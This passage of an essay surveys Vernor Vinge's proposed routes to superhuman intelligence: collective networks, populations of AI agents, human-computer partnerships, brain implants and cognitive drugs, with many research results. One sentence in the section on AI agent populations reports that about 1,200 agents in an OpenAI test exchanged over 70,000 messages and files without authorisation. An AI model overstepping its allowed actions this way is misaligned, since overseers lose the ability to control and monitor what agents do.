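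The AI researcher Ben Goertzel doubted that growth and better links would be enough for a network to "wake up". In *Creating Internet Intelligence* (2002), he described a first phase in which computers improve communication between people, a second in which AI programs distributed across the Internet turn it into a coherent mind in its own right, and a third in which people become part of that mind. His company, Webmind, tried to build such a program but ran out of money in 2001. Goertzel's version includes people, but it needs much of the AI that Vinge's second path had seemed to avoid.

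Moravec found Stock's account convincing, but thought Stock had overlooked a danger of being a single organism. He took speculative bubbles, worldwide depressions and failures of national power grids as signs that a fault might spread through the whole organism. He wrote that he would have more confidence in Metaman when there were several of them around the solar system or nearby stars.

### Were firms and markets already superhuman?

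If people working together can form a superhuman entity, such entities may have existed for a long time. Vinge recalled that when he raised the Singularity at the 1982 AI conference, someone in the audience said that this version of it had happened centuries ago. Damien Sullivan developed the point in an email discussion of Vinge's ideas by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998). He had heard that no single person fully understands a Boeing 747, yet a company can design and build one. The company's chief executive has an ordinary human mind, but his or her decisions rest on a superhuman amount of earlier work by others. Markets let people form such organisations, dissolve them and recombine the parts, as the United States did for the Moon landings. Sullivan concluded that, in terms of superhuman beings and accomplishments, the Singularity had already happened, thanks to language, money, writing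 and law.

In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, Vinge (2005) conceded much of this, describing humanity as a whole as "already a greater-than-human source of wisdom". He still placed the Singularity in the future, so success on the second path must mean more than achieving something too large for one person. A thousand labourers can dig a longer canal than one can, but this doesn't make them more intelligent. A better test is whether a group can solve problems in many fields that its best member couldn't solve even with plenty of time.

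Small groups sometimes pass the first part of this test. Patrick Laughlin and colleagues (2006), in *Groups Perform Better Than the Best Individuals on Letters-to-Numbers Problems*, gave students a code in which ten letters stood for the digits 0 to 9. Solvers proposed sums in letters, learned the answers in letters, and tried to work out the code in as few steps as possible. Groups of three, four or five needed fewer steps than the best of an equal number of people working alone. Pairs did no better than the better of two individuals. However, members can easily check answers to this puzzle, which makes it easy for a group to adopt the best suggestion.

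Large groups on the Internet have a mixed record. In 1999 Garry Kasparov played a game of chess against "the World", more than 50,000 people who discussed the position online and chose their moves by vote. Kasparov won after 62 moves. He had the advantage of reading his opponents' public discussion, but it also mattered that a beginner's vote counted as much as a master's. Ten years later the mathematician Timothy Gowers invited readers of his blog to find a new proof of a known theorem. According to *Massively collaborative mathematics* (2009), by Gowers and Michael Nielsen, 27 people wrote about 800 substantial comments in 37 days and solved the main problem. Contributors could build on a good idea without a vote, although nobody knows how long Gowers would have needed alone.

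A modern firm outperforms its best employee over a wide range of work, but it does not obviously meet Vinge's definition of the Singularity, which also requires existing models of the future to stop working. Economists have studied firms for generations and can predict some of their behaviour. Sullivan accepted that replacing individuals with a merged pool of minds might be revolutionary for the people involved, even if economists saw only a modest increase in national output. His argument is much stronger against the claim that superhuman intelligence must be new than against the claim that a different kind of superhuman intelligence could change history.

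In *Signs of the singularity* (2008), Vinge wrote that a pure "Internet Scenario" was the most likely to leave people arguing about whether the Singularity had happened, because there might be no explicit evidence of a superhuman player.

### Measuring the intelligence of groups

Psychologists have a narrower way to study group intelligence. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists explain this pattern by a general factor of intelligence. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Anita Woolley, Christopher Chabris and colleagues (2010) looked for the same pattern in small groups. They studied 699 people, with 40 groups of three in the first study and 152 groups of two to five in the second. The groups solved visual puzzles, brainstormed, made moral judgements and negotiated over limited resources.

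In the first study, one factor accounted for 43% of the variation in scores, while the next largest accounted for 18%. A group's score on this collective factor correlated at 0.52 with its success at draughts against a computer, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The members' average intelligence correlated at only 0.19, too weak to distinguish from chance in a sample of that size. Groups scored higher when members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes and when members shared the conversation more evenly. Groups with more women also scored higher, largely because the women did better on the test of reading emotions.

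Later researchers disputed both the factor and its causes. Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta (2017), in *Smart groups of smart people*, ran three studies with 312 people and found that members' individual IQ accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups. They found no benefit from taking equal turns in conversation or from having more women in the group. Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, reanalysed published data and found little support for a single general factor. They pointed out that a few groups making little effort on every task could produce much of the pattern.

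The largest combined analysis favours Woolley. Christoph Riedl and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups*, combined 22 studies covering 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. They found a general factor, and the way a group worked together predicted it better than the members' individual skill did. Woolley was a co-author, so the check is not wholly independent, but its sample is far larger than Bates and Gupta's. A general factor in group performance now looks fairly likely, though how much of it comes from individual intelligence remains unclear.

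Even if the factor were firmly established, it would be limited evidence for the second path. It ranks groups against one another, so the highest-scoring group could still do worse than its best member. The experiments also used small groups and tasks that lasted a few hours at most. They suggest that better ways of working together can make a team more capable, as Vinge hoped groupware would, but they do not show that the improvement continues as a group grows to millions.

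### Digital Gaia

In another version, the network consists of small processors in everyday objects, and people are no longer the main source of intelligence. The processors would have sensors to observe their surroundings and devices to act on them, and some would be inside people's bodies. Vinge mentioned this possibility briefly in 1993, writing that if networks reached enough embedded systems, "our artifacts as a whole" might seem to have suddenly woken. By 1998 he considered it the most likely route, and he later named it Digital Gaia, after the idea that life on Earth forms a single self-regulating system.

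Vinge (2005), in *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, described how the processors would exchange information with the phrase "Reality should be its own database." Each object would track its own identity and location and communicate with others nearby, and messages could travel around the world from neighbour to neighbour. A stretch of road might detect ice and alert cars, which would slow down and send new arrival times to a hospital. No processor would need a model of the whole city, but together they could monitor and adjust the physical world in millions of places at once, which no single computer or person could do. Vinge expected the result to exceed human intelligence without resembling it, and thought it would be harder to deny than the Internet version because everyday objects would behave so strangely.

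The hardware is spreading quickly. The market-research firm IoT Analytics expected about 21 billion connected devices to be in use by the end of 2025. But many of them send data to a company's servers and take instructions from there, and devices from different makers often cannot communicate directly. This is more like remote control than Vinge's network of neighbours. Adding more devices would not be enough to change that. Someone would also have to give them common standards, a reason to cooperate and software that could turn local exchanges into useful behaviour by the whole network.

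Vinge also worried about depending on so many chips. He thought embedded processors made goods so cheap that people would ignore a risk they could not quantify, such as an electromagnetic pulse that might disable much of the world's electronics. He suggested encouraging hobbyists who build things without semiconductors, in case civilisation ever had to restart without them. He worried less about software, provided that people used several different kinds. An accident in July 2024 partly supports him. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines and hospitals, but machines running other systems kept working.

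### Populations of AI agents

The parts of a network can also be AI agents, programs in which a language model plans steps and uses tools such as a web browser to complete a task. In his 1996 essay, Vinge imagined a similar worldwide reasoning system whose billions of nodes, many of them superhuman, merged to work on a very hard problem and then split into smaller minds when that was more efficient. Today's agents exchange written messages and files, much as people do, instead of merging, but developers can run thousands of copies of one agent at the same time.

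*How we built our multi-agent research system* (Anthropic, June 2025) describes a lead agent that divides a question among several assistants, which search in parallel and report back. The system did 90.2% better on Anthropic's own research test than the lead model working alone, but it used far more computing. In a related analysis of a web-search test, the amount of text the agents processed explained 80% of the variation in their performance. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from doing more work, as when more people dig a canal.

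Yubin Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, made a fairer comparison by giving single agents and teams the same tools and similar computing budgets. They tested 180 combinations of models, tasks and team designs, and found that whether a team outperformed a single agent depended heavily on the structure of the task. On financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, a team with a coordinator did 80.9% better than a single agent. On planning tasks where each step depended on the one before, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse, as the agents used up their budgets on communication and errors spread between them.

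Nenad Tomašev, Matija Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, argued that general ability might still appear first in a group of AI agents. They called this a "patchwork AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that can do most of what people can. One agent might plan a financial report, another find the company's filings, a third extract the figures and a fourth analyse them, though none could do the whole job. If enough specialised agents could find, hire and check one another, the network might handle almost any task without anyone having built a general system. This is Sullivan's argument about firms, with software in place of employees. It is a hypothesis about how such a market could develop. The main alternative is that a single model may become so broadly capable that hiring specialists is no longer worth the trouble.

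Large populations of agents can also develop habits that their members don't have on their own. Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, repeatedly paired agents at random and rewarded both when they chose the same name from a list. Each agent could see only its own recent games, yet populations of up to 200 settled on a shared name. They also favoured some names over others even when individual agents, tested alone, showed no preference, so the bias came from the interactions. However, agreeing on a name takes very little intelligence, and the experiment did not test whether larger groups solve harder problems.

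A bigger trial began in January 2026, when Moltbook opened as a discussion site for AI agents. It soon claimed about 1.5 million accounts, but the security company Wiz reported that only about 17,000 people were behind them. Ming Li, Xirui Li and Tianyi Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, found that the agents wrote a great deal but hardly adapted to one another. No agent kept a lasting influence, and the population did not reach a consensus. They attributed this to the lack of a shared memory. USENET's administrators had a shared memory because they learned from the answers they read and could apply them the next time a machine failed.

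Agents with a common task can coordinate much more. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), METR reported that about 1,200 agents in an OpenAI test exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files without authorisation.

### Could a group be conscious?

If waking up requires conscious experience, the network itself would have to be conscious. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2015) argued in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious* that this is less absurd than it sounds. Materialists hold that people are conscious because of how their physical parts are organised. Schwitzgebel imagined intelligent squid-like aliens whose limbs can detach and keep thinking together by exchanging light signals, and mammoth-like aliens with ant colonies in place of brain cells. If these creatures behaved as intelligently as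 people, it would seem prejudiced to deny that they were conscious merely because their parts were scattered or were themselves animals.

The United States, Schwitzgebel argued, also has a huge number of parts that exchange information. It responds to threats, pursues goals and keeps records of its own condition. A materialist who accepts that the aliens are conscious therefore needs a good reason to deny that the country is. He did not claim to have proved that the United States is conscious, and a reader may prefer to give up one of his assumptions. The most vulnerable is that the country behaves enough like an animal to count as conscious. It doesn't converse or have facial expressions of its own, and its government's statements come from people who are already conscious.

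In Zorpette and Horgan's *The Singularity* (2008), a special report in the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, the neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi gave a possible reason to deny that a country is conscious. On their theory, consciousness depends on how much information a system generates as a whole, beyond what its parts generate separately. A digital camera with a million light sensors can record an enormous number of images, but each sensor works independently, so cutting the chip into pieces would lose nothing that mattered, unlike cutting the connections within a brain. A network of people seems to fall between the two, since its members affect one another but exchange far less information than the parts of one brain. The theory is controversial, and in 2023 more than a hundred researchers signed an open letter that called it pseudoscience.

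Under Tononi's theory, one conscious mind also cannot exist inside another, so only the most integrated system in an overlapping set is conscious. If stronger links between people made a group more integrated than any single brain, the theory implies that the group would become conscious and its members would stop being conscious as individuals. Vinge described a similar fear in 1993, writing that even an Internet that woke up "along with all mankind" could be seen as a nightmare. He cited *Vacuum Flowers*, a novel by Michael Swanwick in which a collective mind has absorbed the population of Earth.

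## The third path: close links between people and computers

On Vinge's third path, a person works so closely with a computer that the person can reasonably be considered superhumanly intelligent. Looking up a fact on a phone is a tiny step along this path, and wiring a computer into the brain would be a large one. As with networks, Vinge expected this kind of intelligence amplification (IA) to be easier than pure AI, because it only has to add to abilities that people already have. Someone building an AI would first have to work out "what we really are" and then build a machine that is all of that.

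Vinge's argument for this path assumes that engineers must understand a mind before they can build one. Deep learning weakened that assumption, because training finds settings that no engineer could have written down, and language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing. AI developers therefore also started from what people can already do, but without keeping a person in the system. They can copy a trained model thousands of times, run it on faster chips or redesign it, which they can't do with the person in a human-computer team.

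The claim holds up better for the early steps. In Vinge's example of a PhD taking an intelligence test with a good workstation, the person understood the questions, and the machine supplied memory and calculation. This took no breakthrough, but the later steps could still be hard. By late 2026, AI models could outdo nearly everyone at mathematical problems with checkable answers, and much of what a computer added to its user's abilities came from AI.

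### Licklider and Engelbart

The idea of such a partnership is much older than Vinge's essay. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) compared it to the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, neither of which can reproduce without the other. He hoped that brains and computers would be coupled so tightly that the pair would "think as no human brain has ever thought". He distinguished this partnership from tools that only extend the user's arm or eye, and from automatic systems in which people do the jobs that the designers failed to automate.

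In 1957 Licklider recorded what he did during the hours he thought of as work. He spent about 85% of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think. He once needed to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech through noise, but no two had measured the noise in the same way. He spent several hours converting the results to a common measure, then saw the answer in a few seconds. He proposed that computers do the searching, calculating and plotting, while people set the goals, suggest hypotheses, judge the results and deal with very unlikely situations.

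Licklider's figure implies a limit, which he did not calculate, on how much a computer could speed up his work. If a computer did the 85% instantly, the remaining 15% would still take as long as before, so the work would go 1/0.15, or about 6.7, times as fast. A better computer could not raise that number while the person's share stayed the same. The figure comes from one man's record of himself, and it leaves out a second benefit. Licklider noticed that he had been avoiding problems because the clerical work was too heavy, and a computer could let him take them on.

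Licklider expected the partnership to be temporary. He conceded that machines alone would probably dominate thinking in the distant future, and he cited an Air Force study group's estimate that they would do little thinking of military value before 1980. That left about five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, though he said the 15 might be 10 or 500. He therefore saw IA as a stage on the way to AI, whereas Vinge saw it as an alternative route to the same result.

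The engineer Douglas Engelbart, in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), treated a person's tools, language, methods and training as one system that designers should improve as a whole. On this view, a better machine may do little for someone who has not learned how to work with it. His example was an imaginary writing machine that could copy passages from old drafts into new ones. This small improvement would let a writer put thoughts down in any order and rearrange them later, making it practical to handle more complicated arguments. *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* (Engelbart, 1963) defined augmentation as an increase in a person's ability to approach a complex situation, understand it and find solutions.

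### Vinge's projects for human-computer teams

Vinge's list of IA projects includes groupware and the Internet, which belong to the second path. The other projects involve one user and a machine. He suggested that people help computers with "hill-climbing", a method of searching for the best solution. Each possible solution is a point on a landscape, and better solutions are higher. A program that always steps uphill can get stuck on a minor peak, and a person with a good display might notice a more promising region.

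Foldit, an online game that scientists at the University of Washington released in 2008, works much like this. Players adjust a model of a protein to find its most stable shape, and a program handles the small corrections. Researchers had tried for more than a decade to work out the structure of an enzyme from a monkey virus, and in 2011 players produced a model good enough for them to succeed. In 2020, however, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted many protein structures almost as accurately as laboratory experiments could, without any players.

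In art, Vinge wanted people and computers to combine their abilities in ways that went beyond labour-saving tools. He praised the work of Karl Sims, whose programs produced a set of images. A person chose the most attractive, and the programs varied and combined those to make the next set. Today's image generators also let the user choose and revise, but they need much less human guidance to produce a polished picture. Vinge also called for access to computers and networks away from a desk. He noted that companies were already working on this for commercial reasons, and smartphones have since given it to billions of people.

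Vinge was less satisfied with decision-support systems, programs that help people such as managers and doctors make decisions. He thought they behaved too much like oracles, and that the user should guide the program as much as the program informed the user. A chatbot allows this because its user can object, add facts or ask for another approach.

### Chess as a test

Vinge's proposal to admit human-computer teams to chess tournaments led to the clearest test of IA, because chess has rules, opponents and a score. In June 1998, in León, Spain, Garry Kasparov and Veselin Topalov played six games of what Kasparov called "Advanced Chess", in which each player could consult a computer. Kasparov recalled in "The Chess Master and the Computer" (2010) that he had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid chess a month earlier, but that the match with computers ended 3–3 because the machines cancelled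 his advantage in calculating tactics.

From 2005 the website Playchess held "freestyle" tournaments, which admitted any combination of people and computers. Kasparov wrote that in the first one, teams of people and machines dominated even the strongest computers. Two American amateurs won, using three computers at once and beating teams that included grandmasters. They were good at choosing which positions the machines should examine and at comparing the answers. Kasparov concluded that a better working method could matter more than a stronger player or a faster machine, much as Engelbart would have expected.

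The advantage lasted for some years. In a freestyle event in 2014, according to the writer Kevin Kelly, mixed teams won 53 games and engines playing alone won 42. Engines have since become so strong that a person has very little to correct. The highest human rating is Magnus Carlsen's 2882, reached in 2014, while leading engines are now rated around 3600 on engine rating lists. The two scales are not strictly comparable, but the gap is far too large for the mismatch to matter. Under the usual formula, a player rated 700 points below an opponent can expect to score 1/(1 + 10^(700/400)) points per game, or about 1.7 points in 100 games.

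The partnership survives in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use engines. Nearly all games in its recent world championship finals have been draws. This may partly reflect the game itself, since most experts believe that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. Even so, the human contribution went from decisive to almost irrelevant in about two decades. Chess is also unusually favourable to machines, because the goal never changes and a program can practise against itself millions of times.

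### When a person still improves the pair

Outside chess, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. According to the summary in *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, people with AI did better than people alone in 85% of the studies, by an average of 0.64 standard deviations, enough to move a typical performer from the 50th percentile to about the 74th. But the pairs did worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 standard deviations, equivalent to a fall from the 50th percentile to about the 41st.

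Losses were most common in decision tasks, and pairs did relatively better when creating something new. Vaccaro and colleagues also found that pairs gained when the person was better than the AI and lost when the AI was better. Almost all these experiments used systems much weaker than those of 2026, so the averages are now mainly of historical interest. The pattern is more likely to have lasted, because it has a simple explanation.

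If an AI answers 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, a person answers 70% correctly, and their errors are unrelated, then both are right on 63% of the questions and both are wrong on 3%. They disagree on the other 34%, with the AI right on 27% and the person right on 7%. Someone who always follows the AI scores 90%, and someone who always knows which of them to trust scores 97%. To beat the AI, the person has to settle more than about 79% of the disagreements correctly. If the AI improves to 99%, that threshold rises to almost 98%. A better AI therefore leaves less to gain from human judgement and more to lose from mistakes in it.

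Some of the poor results may have occurred because people had no chance to learn when the AI was reliable. In a reanalysis of the same evidence, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reports that most experiments neglected conditions that help people learn, such as telling them afterwards whether they had been right. Pairs that received this feedback tended to do better. When the AI also explained its advice, pairs with feedback outperformed the better of the human or AI working alone, while pairs without it fell short. Because these comparisons are between studies, other differences might explain the results, and the reanalysis calls for experiments that vary the feedback directly.

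A person can also fail to tell the AI what it needs to know. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Andrew Bean and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical cases and asked what might be wrong and what to do. Language models given the full cases named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People who consulted the same models named one less than 34.5% of the time, no better than people who used their normal sources. Many of those consulting the models left out important details or failed to recognise the right answer among several suggestions. The models were already out of date when the results appeared, but a more capable model would still have to get the facts from the patient.

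Professionals have had more success working with AI. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* covers 140 studies published up to October 2025, and most found benefits for human-AI teams, especially in reading scans and other diagnostic work. The benefits depended on training, on how well the AI suited the task and on whether clinicians trusted it the right amount. Few of the studies measured whether patients did better. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2025) tested 776 Procter & Gamble employees on developing new products. One person with AI produced ideas about as good as those of two people without it.

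However, even experts can work more slowly with AI. In July 2025 METR reported on 16 experienced programmers who completed 246 tasks on software they knew well. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster. When METR repeated the study with newer tools, it found signs of a speed-up but considered the figures unreliable, partly because many programmers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI.

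These results suggest that people add most when they have information the AI lacks, when they are better at part of the task, or when they can easily check the AI's work. For example, a doctor who has examined the patient can improve on a model given only the notes, even if the model has far more medical knowledge. The advantage of having extra information may last longest, though it shrinks whenever someone gives the AI the missing information. People also choose the goal, but none of these experiments tested that because the researchers had set it.

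### Vinge's figures for a direct link to the brain

A direct connection between brain and computer might seem to remove any difficulty in communicating with the machine. Science-fiction writers had described such links for decades, and Vinge cited Poul Anderson's story "Kings Who Die" (1962) and his own "Bookworm, Run!". He thought researchers could already do useful work on these links. Engineers had built small electrode arrays that connected to severed nerves as the nerves regrew, and he saw artificial limbs as a near-term step toward communication with the brain.

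For links to the brain itself, Vinge started with low speeds. He wrote that even 100 bits per second would be very useful to stroke patients who could otherwise only choose from menus. A slow link would not have to reach exactly the right neurons, because people can learn to control whatever signals it picks up. Vinge did not explain why he chose 100 bits per second. Computers commonly use eight bits for each letter, so that speed is 12.5 letters per second, or about 150 five-letter words per minute, which is close to ordinary speech.

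The next figure was about one million bits per second, for a connection to the optic nerve. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, put the nerve's full capacity at no more than about 100 million bits per second. They multiplied its million fibres by 50 signals per second and two bits per signal. Vinge's figure is a conservative estimate of capacity, since it amounts to only one bit per second for each fibre. He thought the obstacle was making the connection, because engineers would need to know the fine structure of the visual system and place a huge number of electrodes with great precision.

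A connection that takes over the optic nerve can use the brain's existing visual circuits, but the user would lose some or all of their sight. Vinge thought adding a fast channel alongside the existing ones would be vastly harder, because an adult brain has no circuits ready to interpret it. He proposed placing electrodes in animal embryos while their brains were still forming, so that the brains might build those circuits themselves. The embryos would have access to complex simulated neural structures as they grew. He expected no IA success in the first years, but thought such work might eventually produce animals with additional senses and "interesting intellectual abilities".

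Experiments give some support to both halves of this argument. Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Mriganka Sur (2000) operated on newborn ferrets so that fibres from the eye grew into the pathway for hearing. As adults, the ferrets responded to light arriving by this route as something they saw, so a young brain can adapt a region to an unusual input. But adult brains can also learn to use a slow new channel. Eric Thomson, Rafael Carra and Miguel Nicolelis (2013) connected an infrared detector to the touch area of adult rats' brains, and the rats learned to find infrared sources, which they cannot see.

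*Brain implantation of soft bioelectronics via embryonic development* (Hao Sheng and colleagues, 2025) came close to the first step of Vinge's proposal. The researchers laid a stretchable mesh of electrodes on the part of frog embryos that becomes the brain. As the tissue folded, it carried the mesh inside, and the electrodes recorded brain activity while the tadpoles developed. This shows that a growing brain can incorporate electronics. The researchers used the mesh to observe the brain and did not connect it to a computer that might have extended the animal's abilities, so the more ambitious part of Vinge's idea remains untested.

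### What implants do for patients

A brain-computer interface reads signals from the brain, or sends signals into it, without using muscles or senses. The fastest implants for communication record from areas that control movement. The patient tries to write or speak, and a trained network converts the resulting brain activity into text. A language model then helps choose the most likely words.

Frank Willett and colleagues reported two of the main advances. *High-performance brain-to-text communication via handwriting* (2021) describes an implant used by a man paralysed by a spinal injury, and *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* (2023) describes one used by a woman with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerves controlling muscles. Sean Metzger and colleagues, in *A high-performance neuroprosthesis for speech decoding and avatar control* (2023), placed electrodes on the surface of the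 brain of a woman who had lost her speech to a stroke. Nicholas Card and colleagues described an implant used by a man with ALS in *An Accurate and Rapidly Calibrating Speech Neuroprosthesis* (2024), and in 2025 they reported on his long-term use of it at home.

The last column of the table applies Zheng and Meister's method for typing, which counts five letters per word and one bit per letter. It ignores errors.

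| Method | Electrodes used | Words per minute | Errors | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willett and colleagues, 2021 (handwriting) | 192 | 18 | about 6% of letters | 1.5 |
| Willett and colleagues, 2023 (speech) | 128 | 62 | 24% of words | 5.2 |
| Metzger and colleagues, 2023 (speech) | 253 | 78 | 25% of words | 6.5 |
| Card and colleagues, 2024 (speech) | 256 | 32 | 2.5% of words | 2.7 |
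| Card and colleagues, 2025 (speech at home) | 256 | 56 | under 1% of words in formal tests | 4.7 |
| Expert typist | none | 120 | not given | 10 |
| Recommended speed for narration | none | 160 | not given | 13 |

The results are not fully comparable, because Metzger's system chose from about 1,000 words, while Card's and Willett's speech systems could choose from 125,000. Still, the fall in errors is a large change for a patient, from about one wrong word in four at a 24% error rate to one in a hundred at 1%. The man in Card's study used his implant for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years and could keep working full-time.

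These implants restore a lost ability, and someone who can already speak or type would communicate more slowly through one. Pointing at a screen is also slower with an implant than with a mouse. The company Neuralink, which implants 1,024 electrodes, said in 2024 that its first patient had reached 8 bits per second with a cursor, while its own engineers reached about 10 with a mouse. Cheaper devices that don't require surgery fall much further behind the mouse. In *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, a headband reached 0.32 to 0.47 bits per second, and the mouse reached 4.78 to 6.37.

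Sending information into the brain has been harder. In 2024 Zheng and Meister wrote that after decades of work on retinal implants, every patient was still legally blind. Frank Holz and colleagues (2025) reported a better result with a wireless chip of 378 light-sensitive pixels, placed under the retina of people who had lost their central vision to age-related disease. After a year, 26 of the 32 patients the researchers could test had meaningfully better sight, and most could read letters or words with special glasses. But 378 pixels is tiny compared with the optic nerve's million fibres, and the vision they provide is far below normal.

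### The bottleneck of ten bits per second

More electrodes would probably narrow the gap between implants and healthy people. Whether they could take anyone far beyond normal ability depends on what sets the limit, and Zheng and Meister argue that thinking itself does. They measure behaviour in bits, where one bit is a choice between two equally likely options. An expert typist produces two words per second, and English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit. At five letters per word, that is 2 × 5 × 1 = 10 bits per second. Variations in how hard the typist presses the keys do not count, because they don't change the text.

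A typist's fingers might limit the rate, but blindfolded speedcubing separates taking in information from acting on it. A competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits of information. One record-holder inspected the cube for about 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits per second. Even without counting the time spent turning the cube, this was only slightly faster than typing. Most of the other tasks in the paper, from memorising binary digits to recognising objects, fall between 5 and 50 bits per second.

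The eye's light-sensitive cells collect more than a billion bits per second, about a hundred million times what behaviour uses. People seem to discard nearly all of this and pursue one line of thought at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider moves one after another. Elon Musk has said he founded Neuralink to create a fast link with AI because communicating through the fingers is too slow. Zheng and Meister predict that his brain would still communicate at about 10 bits per second through such a link, so he could use a telephone instead.

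The exact number is open to dispute. The same paper lists speech at 39 bits per second, based on a study of 17 languages, but its own calculation for spoken English gives 13. Part of the difference is that the methods account for different amounts of a language's predictability. A limit of 40 bits per second would allow communication four times faster than typing, but not thousands or millions of times faster.

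The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that the rate would be far higher if it included the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, but he found the argument about conscious tasks "pretty airtight". His objection matters more for a device that helps someone walk, which has to handle those signals, than for the third path, which is about making people more intelligent.

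Matt Angle, whose company Paradromics makes brain implants, has a commercial interest in fast connections, but his technical point is sound. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, he compares an implant to a police camera that reads number plates. A plate has only a few characters, but the camera needs a detailed picture to read them. Likewise, an implant may have to record a great deal of brain activity to extract a few bits of intention. Angle also argues that people want to see a face or move their own arm, and would not be satisfied with a spoken description or a robot that did everything for them. These are good reasons to build better implants for patients, but they don't imply that such implants would speed up thought, and Angle himself accepts that human decisions are slow.

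Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, separates three things that people often call bandwidth: the signals an implant can record, the brain states a computer can identify from them, and the information a person can actually use or confirm. Recording more signals need not bring an equal increase in usable information. In one small example, many of the electrode threads in Neuralink's first patient slipped out of place after surgery, but once the company improved the software, he controlled the cursor better than before.

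Confirmation matters because people think many words that they do not intend to say. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Erin Kunz and colleagues (2025) decoded words that patients only imagined saying. Their system also picked up some numbers that patients were counting silently and had not been told to communicate. The researchers showed that having the patient think a password to switch the decoder on could prevent unwanted output. A faster implant would pick up more unintended words, and the user would still have to decide what to send. Jiang therefore expects real gains at first, from fewer errors and less effort, and much smaller gains later.

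Jiang also doubts that an implant could install physical skills. Copying a pianist's brain activity into another person would not work well unless it suited the recipient's hands, muscles and habits of correcting errors. Stimulation might speed up practice without replacing it. Jiang leaves open whether a device could write purely factual knowledge into a brain, and whether there is a faster stream of thought that behaviour doesn't reveal. Experiments based on typing and puzzles would miss such a stream.

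Vinge's embryo proposal avoids part of the objection, because it would change how the brain develops rather than speed up a fully developed one. A brain that grew up with extra circuits might be able to follow several lines of thought at once. No experiment has shown this, and the ferret experiments show only that developing tissue can process a different kind of input.

A fast link may not be necessary. Zheng and Meister point out that a paralysed person could direct a capable robot with a few words, and the robot would work out the movements. Similarly, ten bits per second is enough to give a powerful AI a goal and approve its plan. The pair might then do things no person could do alone, but the machine would do most of the thinking. This partnership would need the same advances in AI as Vinge's first path, and it would lose the main advantage he claimed for IA, which was that people already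 have the abilities that are hardest to build.

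## The fourth path: improving the human brain through biology

Vinge's fourth path is to make people more intelligent through biology, without connecting them to a machine. He gave it one sentence, "Biological science may find ways to improve upon the natural human intellect", and named no method. Later in the essay, he discusses living brains only in projects that would connect them to electronics.

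In the NASA text, biology was the only path that Vinge did not tie to better computer hardware. In a later note, he said that biology also depends on hardware, "in an indirect way". He did not explain how, but genetics offers a clear example. To find the DNA differences that go with high test scores, researchers compare hundreds of thousands of people at millions of points in the genome, which would be impractical without computers. But today's computers can do this work, and progress now depends more on how many people provide both DNA and test results. If hardware stalled at its 2026 level, this path would be hurt much less than the other three.

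### Drugs and brain stimulation

Drugs are the simplest method, and they work on adults within hours. The best-studied are methylphenidate, a treatment for attention disorders sold as Ritalin, and modafinil, a treatment for excessive sleepiness. Both act on chemical messengers that help people stay alert and attentive. Carl Roberts and colleagues (2020) combined trials in healthy adults and found an average benefit of 0.21 standard deviations for methylphenidate, 0.12 for modafinil and none for amphetamine. On an IQ scale, where a standard deviation is 15 points, the two benefits would be about 3 and 2 points, although the trials mostly measured memory, attention and self-control.

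Concentrating harder does not always produce better thinking. Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues (2023) gave 40 people puzzles in which they had to pack the most valuable set of items into a bag with a weight limit. People worked longer and tried more combinations on the drugs, but chose their moves less well. Those who did better than average on a placebo tended to do worse than average on a drug.

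Electrical stimulation sends a weak current through the scalp to change how readily neurons fire. Jared Horvath, Jason Forte and Olivia Carter (2015) reviewed single sessions in healthy people and found no reliable effect on thinking. Repeated sessions look more promising. Shrey Grover and colleagues (2022) stimulated people aged 65 to 88 for 20 minutes on four days in a row, and their memory for lists of words improved for at least a month. But memory has usually declined by that age, so the treatment may have restored lost ability. Nothing in this research suggests that a drug or a current could take a healthy person beyond the human range.

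### Choosing among embryos

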